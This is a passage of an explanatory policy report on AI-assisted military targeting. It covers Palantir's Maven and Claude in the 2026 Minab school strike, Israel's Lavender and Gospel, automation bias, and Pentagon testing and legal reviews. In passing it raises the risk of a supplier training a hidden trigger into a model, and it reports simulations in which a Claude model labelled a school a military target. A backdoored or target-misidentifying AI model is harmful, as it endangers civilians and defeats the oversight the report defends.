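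Congress could settle the two questions by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The limits would apply to every supplier's model, and no company would have to risk its contracts to defend them. Someone with access to the Pentagon's records would still have to check whether the military was complying.

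## Tracing a strike afterwards: Maven in Iran and Lavender in Gaza

When a strike kills civilians, an investigator has to find out whether the intelligence was wrong, the software failed, or someone approved the target without a proper check. Targeting platforms make these causes harder to tell apart because they put the intelligence, the software's suggestions and the approval on one screen. The US military used such a platform, the Maven Smart System, to choose targets in Iran in 2026. The Israeli military reportedly used two systems of its own, Lavender and Gospel, in Gaza. Much of what outsiders know about how officers used these systems comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

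### From sensor data to an approved target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Google withdrew in 2018 because its employees objected, and Palantir took over the work, according to Defense One (2026). The name now covers both a government programme and a Palantir platform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, runs the programme, which uses computer vision to pick out possible targets. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, combines imagery with many other kinds of data. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command uses the platform.

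Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference that Maven replaces eight or nine separate systems. He also said that commanders can identify a target and choose how to attack it by clicking on a screen, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The table combines his description with press accounts of the wider process. The last column lists records that would help an investigator, though little is public about which of them the military keeps.

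| Step | What happens | Who supplies it | Useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and phone location data feed the system | Military and intelligence agencies, commercial data sellers | Source and date of each item |
| Recognize | Computer vision marks vehicles, buildings and other objects | NGA's programme and its vendors | Model version, detections and confidence scores |
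| Combine | The platform puts everything on one map, and a language model summarizes documents | Palantir, with Anthropic's Claude | Searches, documents retrieved, summaries produced |
| Propose | The platform lists possible targets by type and ranks them | Palantir's software, using the military's target data | The list as it appeared, with ranks and reasons |
| Match | It suggests a unit, a weapon and a route | Palantir's software | Options shown and option chosen |
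| Approve | Officers and lawyers review the target, and a commander authorizes the strike | The command running the war | Names, times, objections and changes |
| Assess | Damage reports feed the next target list | Military and intelligence agencies | Intended and actual effects |

Accounts of Claude's part differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scans and summarizes relevant documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but "does not directly create targets". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions may refer to different steps. With a log of prompts and answers, an inspector could tell whether Claude only summarized a file or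 put a site on the target list.

Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, in Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are old, and current models may do much better because computer vision has improved since. The figures also don't include the share of proposed targets that are wrong, which is what a commander most needs to know. They have little bearing on a building that the military had already listed as a target.

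### What the government asked its vendors to deliver

The Pentagon first paid for Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. NGA officials told GAO that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the project depended on because the contracts did not specify them. The officials have since begun adding measures of model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to compare products before committing to a larger purchase.

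The officials also struggled to decide which rights to data and intellectual property they needed to keep later contracts competitive. They held a two-day meeting on the subject with lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers, but still wanted more training afterwards. Later contracts had more specific terms on who owns the data.

GAO studied NGA's programme, so its findings do not show what the military may inspect in Palantir's platform. Bivens reports in *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* that Stanley has called that platform Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, nearly three times what it had budgeted in 2024.

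Missing requirements cause trouble after an accident as well as during development, because an investigator needs to know what the buyer asked the software to do before calling an output a failure. If the contract did not require a warning about old intelligence, its absence may be a serious weakness in the military's process without being a breach by the supplier.

### The strike on the school in Minab

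The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times found from satellite images that the building had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the walls coloured blue and pink. A search of Iranian business listings would also have found the school.

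Missiles hit the school between 10.30 and 11.30 on the morning of February 28, 2026, a school day. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that they were American Tomahawks. The mission used interviews, satellite imagery, videos, photographs and munitions analysis, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). It found that one missile struck the lower floor and another the upper floor, where children had moved. It counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and other counts run as high as 175.

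The mission also concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building itself. An officer could have aimed at it accurately while wrongly believing it was a military building, so this finding does not show that anyone knowingly attacked a school. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. A White House spokesperson responded that the Human Rights Council had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

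The UN mission could establish a good deal from outside, much as the hospital researchers could test a sepsis alarm without reading its code. It could identify a weapon from missile fragments and videos, and the position of the impacts helped identify the target. But this evidence cannot show what was on an officer's screen.

### Old intelligence and too much trust

In March, people briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the target data was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, which was running the war. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery from NGA. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the error. Officials said the error was probably human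 and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, also blamed people. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance and military lawyers examine. Central Command keeps a list of such targets that goes back decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

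In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account from people involved in the Pentagon's review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said Maven had included the site in its first-day recommendations and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, Erfan writes in a summary of Bloomberg's findings. With Maven, staff could finish target-list work in minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

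The two accounts can be reconciled. The mistake began with a wrong entry in a human-made database, and Maven apparently passed it on. People who trusted Maven then missed a chance to correct the error. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI overstates what the officials told Bloomberg. Albergotti's headline goes too far in clearing AI of blame, because he was writing six months before the reports of misplaced trust in Maven.

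At least one analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Senator Tim Kaine (Kaine, 2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the military had still kept revalidating the school as a target. He asked which procedures analysts have for reporting concerns and what happens to a target after someone raises one. Answering these questions would not require access to Palantir's source code.

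The military had also cut the staff who might have helped. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm went from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists looked at the Minab site before the strike. More than 1,000 targets were struck in 24 hours, which left little time for a last check. But the site had been on file for years, so there was plenty of time for the earlier checks, and the rush explains only why the last one failed.

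A similar error happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA relied on old maps and told the military that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people.

### What the companies say, and what remains secret

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as an implicit admission, which goes too far, because a company can improve a product that met its specification, and American courts generally do not accept later repairs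 as proof of fault. But the change does suggest that software could have done the check some officers believed it was already doing.

Anthropic has said less about the strike. It cannot see military users' prompts, and Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played.

Albergotti argues that an AI system would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because it could have compared images or found the school online. That is plausible for a system designed to look for reasons not to strike, but it can't safely be assumed of a language model, because a newer Claude model marked an Iranian school as a military target in most of Vals's simulated exercises. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, saying that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm "so they don't get them".

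As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the school strike. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Investigators began interviewing service members in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly complete for months. They said in October that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections on November 3.

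The public therefore does not know who last validated the target, why the 2019 warning had no effect, what Maven displayed about the site, or whether Claude processed any document about it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this was his own assessment.

### The records that would assign the cause

An investigator would need at least five kinds of record. Each of them distinguishes between explanations that now look equally possible.

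| Record | What it would settle about Minab |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether Maven held recent imagery of the school or only the old database entry |
| Versions of the platform and its models | Whether a test run today would reproduce what the system did in February |
| The display, including any confidence score and the date of the intelligence | Whether an officer could have seen that the information was old |
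| Operator actions, with times | Whether anyone opened the imagery, and how long the review took |
| Warnings, including those that people rejected | Whether the system or an analyst raised a doubt, and who dismissed it |

If the logs showed that Maven had new images but ranked the site highly without comparing them with the old entry, the investigator would look at the software's design and the contract's requirements. If Maven had displayed a warning and an officer had clicked past it in five seconds, the investigator would look at that officer's training, workload and orders. If Maven never received newer information, the main fault would lie with the agencies responsible for supplying it.

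A recognition model may correctly identify a large building inside a walled compound with 95 percent confidence. That score does not measure whether soldiers or children use the building. An officer who sees "95 percent" next to a proposed target may take it as the probability that the target is lawful, so the record should state what the score measured.

The military would also have to save a copy of the system soon after the strike. Palantir has changed Maven since February, and someone reviewing today's version could wrongly conclude that officers had been warned about stale data. For the same reason, it would have to keep the target database as it stood that morning, before anyone corrected the entry for the school.

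Good records can contradict what people honestly remember. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members recalled that the aircraft had been descending towards them, but recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it had been climbing. Outsiders could not inspect the Aegis software, but investigators could compare its recorded data with the crew's accounts. The public could read much of the result in a censored version of the investigation that the Navy published that August.

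### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. The anonymous accounts of Minab suggest both, as they describe staff who trusted Maven's recommendation of the site and expected a warning if the intelligence was out of date.

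In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both mistakes with a simulated flight task. All the student volunteers had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the volunteers using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those working without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, the volunteers using it followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

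Experience makes people less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't protect them enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers classified 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The radiologists were doing the work they were trained for, without the time pressure of a war.

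Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to targeting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a computer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, a tendency that levelled off among people with more expertise. Short introductory training could therefore make the problem worse, though the participants were members of the public, not officers.

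None of these experiments can prove that automation bias contributed to the deaths in Minab. An investigator would need to know what evidence the officers had at the time to establish that. If Maven was the only source they had time to consult, the problem was more the task their commanders had given them than their psychology.

An army can measure the bias in its own staff. It could slip known schools and clinics into the target lists of an exercise and count how many the reviewers approve. It could also record the share of real recommendations that reviewers reject. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking its recommendations, and the planted targets would help show which.

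Palantir's new checking function may catch stale entries that people miss, but officers who know that software looks for inconsistencies may check less carefully themselves. The military should test officers and software together, including on cases where the software misses the problem.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's systems differ from Maven mainly in who owns them. Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence branch, reportedly developed Lavender, and the military reportedly built Gospel itself too. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, whereas Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. If the military owns the code and training data, no supplier can refuse to show them to its commanders or lawyers, but classification is still the obstacle for outsiders.

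Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the military allowed up to 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

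At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours. A 20-second check could catch an obvious mistake, such as the wrong sex, but it could hardly establish whether someone was a fighter.

According to Abraham's sources, the military tested Lavender before relying on it. Analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent of them to be correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed wrongly. The true error rate could be higher, because the analysts compared the names with other intelligence and did not know for certain who was a fighter. One source said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, some of whom were civil defence workers. As with the first sepsis alarm,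 a system can score well against labels that do not mean what its users think.

The Israeli military denied the central claim in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The military has openly described Gospel as a tool that recommends targets for a person to check.

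The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a database can contain scores that a model produced. A rule can also require an independent examination while, in practice, approvals take 20 seconds. But the statement that no system tries to predict who is a terrorist contradicts Abraham's sources. It is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 public talk in which a Unit 8200 officer said the unit had used machine learning to find Hamas commanders. Abraham's sources seem more credible on this point, though they were anonymous and may describe only some units or periods.

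Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* overstates the evidence when it calls the Israeli case the "best forensically documented example" of opaque targeting. Interviews are valuable evidence, but forensic documentation would mean approval logs, the scores people received, and the military's own test results. The logs could quickly settle the dispute over the 20 seconds.

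Israel owns the systems, but its military has bought cloud computing and commercial AI from American firms, including Microsoft. After reviewing its work for Israel in 2025, Microsoft said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers. Anthropic was in much the same position with the Pentagon. A foreign supplier may be able to withdraw a service from an army's in-house system, but it will usually know little about any particular strike.

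### What a human approver is responsible for

Military officials often answer concerns about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. This is valuable because a named officer can refuse, and a court or a superior can later ask that officer for reasons. Software cannot be demoted or put on trial. A commander who approves a target knowing that it is a school is not excused because the software recommended it.

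But the approver's name does not by itself show who was at fault. The officer who authorized the Minab strike may have relied on a Defense Intelligence Agency label and on planners who thought someone had already verified it, and might never have seen the analyst's 2019 note. If investigators blamed only that officer, they would overlook the people who left the two databases unconnected and cut the civilian-harm team. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, calls a person who absorbs the blame for a complex system's failure a "moral crumple zone".

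An approver can fairly take responsibility for a decision only if they have enough information, enough time and real power to say no. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Maven also helps the chain of command approve strikes. A platform that presents both the recommendation and the approval form could easily make approval the quickest option. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral, a Chatham House researcher, worries that approval could become "a mere formality".

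Verifying enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day may be possible, although Responsible Statecraft claims that people cannot do it. If each target needs two hours of work, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts. The Defense Intelligence Agency and NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, according to The New York Times. These analysts could check a list of fixed sites over several weeks before a war. They would find it much harder to check moving targets, or new lists that arrive minutes after each attack. Commanders who choose a faster pace than their reviewers can handle are responsible for that choice, whoever approves the individual strikes.

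### Whether opacity creates the accountability gap

Responsible Statecraft argues that AI makes the basis for a targeting decision "by design unknowable" to commanders, lawyers and courts. The article is right that technical opacity can affect targeting, since even the developers of a recognition model or of Lavender may be unable to explain why the system selected a target. A commander who cannot point to facts supporting a strike will have trouble showing that the target was lawful.

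The public lacks an account of the Minab strike chiefly because the Pentagon has not released the one it has. The reported causes are an old database entry, a warning in the wrong system, too few reviewers and misplaced trust. Investigators could understand all of these without interpreting a neural network, and they had apparently finished most of their work by the summer. No public evidence suggests that Palantir or Anthropic refused them anything.

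Technical opacity would matter more if, for example, Claude had summarized a file on the compound and left out a sentence about the school. Perhaps nobody could explain why. But an investigator with the file and the summary could show the omission and check whether an officer had read only the summary. That would be enough to identify a dangerous procedure and probably enough to decide who should have prevented it.

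Lavender's technical opacity might prevent investigators from finding out why a particular man received a high score. But people reportedly decided to use a list with a known error rate of about 10 percent, to allow 20-second checks, and to accept a certain number of civilian deaths. A court or parliamentary inquiry with the power to summon those people could still question them about their decisions.

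Responsible Statecraft proposes compulsory disclosure of algorithms after a strike and independent investigations with binding access, on the model of civil aviation. Disclosing Maven's algorithms would probably have added little to the UN mission's findings about Minab. But binding access to the target file, the approval log and the people who handled them would have let the mission examine how the school got onto the target list and why it stayed there.

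## Military checks before use: testing, weapons reviews and the Pentagon's AI rules

Armies also have procedures for catching a faulty weapon before anyone uses it. Suppose a company offers the Pentagon a drone that flies to an area, searches it and attacks any tank its software recognizes. The company tests the drone, and military testers then try it under realistic conditions. There are also two reviews: senior officials decide whether the Pentagon may develop and field the drone, and lawyers examine whether soldiers could use it lawfully. The military's testing is separate from the two reviews, but all three draw on the same evidence (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*), much of which originates with the supplier.

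| Check | Who does it | What the reviewer needs | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | The supplier | Design, training data, failures found so far | The supplier has all this; the Pentagon gets what the contract lists |
| Operational tests | Military test units, with a central Pentagon office overseeing the larger programmes | The working weapon, realistic targets, the origin of the training data | The central office may see any Pentagon record, but the law does not extend this to the supplier's own files |
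| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Test results, the logic of target selection, plans for monitoring | The military service that wants the weapon |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Error rates and effects in the expected conditions of use | The programme office, from whatever it holds |

None of these procedures requires a supplier to give access to its code, weights or training records. As with data rights, the Pentagon has to get that access through the contract.

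### Who designs the tests

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons like the drone. It requires the military to test such weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and to look for unanticipated behaviour. These rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon. After the first operational tests, the military must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

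Testers must also confirm that someone can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. This is sensible, since an enemy may start disguising its tanks. But if the model is closed, the supplier will normally do the reprogramming, so the test partly measures how fast the supplier responds. A supplier that responds quickly during a trial may be slower in a war, when several customers want changes at once.

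Federal law limits what suppliers may do in the operational tests of major weapon programmes. A contractor that helped develop a system may not set the criteria for judging it, and during the tests its employees may do only the jobs they would do in combat, such as maintenance. The law gives much less protection when the Pentagon buys AI through a small prototype agreement or as a service, because these purchases often aren't part of a major programme.

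Suppliers also influence the tests indirectly. The company chooses the cases for its own early trials, and military testers may start from its account of where the drone works well. In the Defense Innovation Unit's 2022 review, suppliers left even basic details of their algorithms out of their answers, and the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check them. A tester given such answers might not learn that every training picture of a tank was taken in summer. The office could then complete the 299 clean trials that support a failure rate below 1 percent without learning how the drone performs in snow.

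### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to tell lawmakers how well major weapons perform. The office mostly oversees tests that the military services run. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff.

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office went from 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The part that covers land warfare went from 19 positions to four, then rose to five. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

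Some of these removals were harmless. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had cancelled some of the programmes and merged others. In other cases, the office decided that a programme no longer needed oversight. Mainly because the office was overseeing fewer programmes, its workload grew less than the staff cuts would suggest, from about three programmes per civilian position before the order to a little under four by January.

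The services still have to test the weapons that the office no longer oversees. Their test units may do this well, but they belong to the same service that wants the weapon. An outside office can push back when a general is impatient to field a drone despite a disappointing test report. The central office now has less standing to do that because it lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. It also missed Congress's deadline for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing.

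GAO warned that effective oversight would be difficult if the staff shortage continued. It asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster acquisition track. Closed AI weapons could easily fall into either group. The Pentagon's independent testers may also have trouble getting the Pentagon's own data. GAO reported that the office relies on a repository of digital test data managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and that the office lacks enough secure workspace for classified programmes.

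### What the senior review covers

Whether the drone needs a senior review depends on who selects its targets. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The drone is therefore semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if an officer sends it after one formation, but it is autonomous if the officer sends it to attack any T-72 it finds.

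Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Before fielding, the second group must verify that lawyers have completed their review, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand its controls, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its data, use or surroundings.

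Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks and fire only at objects such as missiles, not at people. In these cases a delay of seconds can be fatal, and the targets are comparatively easy to recognize. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

The directive's closest provision to a right of inspection says that weapons should use technologies and data sources "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". But it does not define "auditable" or say which personnel are relevant. A military service could read it as requiring the training records, or as requiring only a set of tests that query the system. The directive is also an internal policy, so it binds Pentagon officials but not suppliers. A programme manager cannot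 use it to get the records from a company if the contract does not provide access to them.

An approved weapon needs another senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings take it substantially outside the earlier approval. Repeating the review for every small correction would be unreasonable, but even a small change in a learned model's training data can change its behaviour a good deal. Officials who see only the supplier's description of an update may therefore struggle to judge whether it requires another review.

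The review would not have helped in the case of the Minab school. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, which probably excludes a platform like Maven. Even if Pentagon lawyers treated Maven as part of a weapon, the review still would not apply, because people choose the targets and Maven would therefore be at most semi-autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would cover the software that has raised the most questions in Iran and Gaza. It would also cover many programs that only sort information, so the Pentagon would need some test of how much a program influences a strike.

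The public can learn little about the reviews that do take place. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Congress can learn somewhat more, because a December 2024 law requires yearly reports to its defence committees on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

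### The order to revise the directive

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that, as part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. Wood and Hamilton, who published on September 23, still used the 2023 version as their main example and listed its revision among the fashionable remedies for slow procurement.

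The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for national security AI and called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. If the Pentagon carries out these measures, they could improve testing more than a new definition of autonomy would.

The memorandum's strictest requirements concern control, which is not surprising after the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum has no matching instruction to obtain weights, training records or a right to inspect them. An agency could therefore comply fully and still be unable to find out whether a supplier had trained a hidden trigger into a model. The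 rule against unapproved changes does help testers, because the version in use should be the one they tested.

Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, assess a memorandum that leaves accountability to the military chain of command instead of an external regulator. This makes clear who is to blame, but it puts a commander who wants a weapon quickly in charge of the people who might advise against it. Even a commander acting in good faith can give more weight to meeting the deadline than to checking the weapon.

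### The legal review and Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the main treaty rule on weapons reviews. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Russia, China, Britain and the other European countries that fly the F-35. It did not bind any of the three states that fought the 2026 war, because the United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign.

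The United States reviews its weapons anyway. According to Wood and Hamilton, it has done so as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. But a government can change its policy without breaking a treaty. The treaty duty is also weak in practice, because Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews or show them to anyone, and only a minority of the parties have publicly described a standing procedure.

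For the drone, a lawyer would mainly want to know whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and keep it away from civilians. That depends on how often it mistakes a tractor or an ambulance for a tank, whether it does so more often in towns, at dusk or in the rain, and what it does when it is unsure. A lawyer could learn most of this from good query tests and almost nothing from the weights. Knowing where the training data came from would also help, because it suggests where the tests might be too easy.

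A weapon's legal review is easier to pass than the name suggests. A US reviewer asks whether the weapon could be used lawfully, so a drone that often confuses tanks with tractors might pass for use in an empty desert. The value of that approval then depends on the limits attached to it and on whether commanders observe them. A review before fielding also cannot settle whether a later strike is lawful, because that depends on what the commander knew at the time.

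Reviewing a weapon is harder for a country that buys it from abroad. Article 36 applies to acquiring a weapon as well as developing one, so Denmark cannot simply rely on an American review. But the treaty does not require the seller to hand over the evidence. A Danish lawyer with questions about the F-35's software can ask the US government, test the aircraft, or advise the government in Copenhagen not to buy it, which is the strongest option legally but the least likely for political reasons.

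Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon, means or method of warfare. There is a good case for counting it as one when its output largely determines what an army attacks, as Lavender's reportedly did. A state that excludes such software may review a bomb carefully without ever asking its lawyers to review the software that recommends where to drop it.

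### GAO's ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, provides some evidence of how the Pentagon applies its AI rules. GAO examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach builds on five ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from a 2021 memo, on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO selected ten of them, including automatic target recognition.

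GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks with using the project in an operational environment.
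- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first result is perhaps the least worrying, because a team that has found risks has at least looked for them. It would be more alarming if all ten had found none. The second is more serious because suppliers build, and testers test, what the requirements specify. If the requirements leave out traceable data or a way to switch the system off, testers may not check for either. The third matters because a team that doesn't monitor its system won't notice a distribution shift.

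Ten selected projects cannot show how common these problems are among all 378. The answers also came from officials involved in the projects, who may have been too generous or ill-informed. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage, when it can be reasonable not to have decided who will monitor them. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal department instruction. But Directive 3000.09 makes the 2020 principles part of Pentagon policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a team working on target recognition has less freedom to ignore them than a team building a planning tool.

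The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help these teams, was authorized to fill ten positions in 2023. Only three were filled in February 2026, or one person for every 126 of the 378 uses, and GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials told GAO that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help them apply the tenets.

The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is also responsible for getting AI into use. The head of that office reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025. The office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, so its warnings must pass through another level to reach the deputy secretary. In January 2026, the Pentagon also gave "responsible AI" an additional meaning when a new strategy called for models without usage limits that might restrict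 lawful military applications. Models subject to Anthropic's two restrictions would not meet that standard.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and define how its Responsible AI forum should work. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR.

### The case that delay is more dangerous

Hegseth argued in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX that, in a race for military AI, the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He also complained about committee cycles that take months or years.

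Wood and Hamilton, who do not want weaker reviews, describe how forces in Ukraine have changed drones, software and tactics within days. A recognition model works better if its developer retrains it on recent pictures from the front, but a full round of testing can take longer than the developer needs to build the next version. An army that insisted on finishing every test might always be using an old model, and its soldiers could die because the drone no longer recognized the enemy.

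Wood and Hamilton argue that cutting paperwork will not solve this, because testing a learned model is slow for technical reasons. Small changes to the data can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. If testers find a defect only when the weapon is ready for use, the developer may have to redo every version built on the defective one. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, since soldiers hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

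Hegseth's comparison also depends on figures that the Pentagon has not made public, above all how many weeks the reviews add and what harm the delay has done. The rules already allow for the most urgent cases through the waiver and the exemption for defensive systems. The argument for speed is good when a drone has to adapt to a new jammer, but much weaker for a list of buildings that has existed for years, like the one that included the school in Minab.

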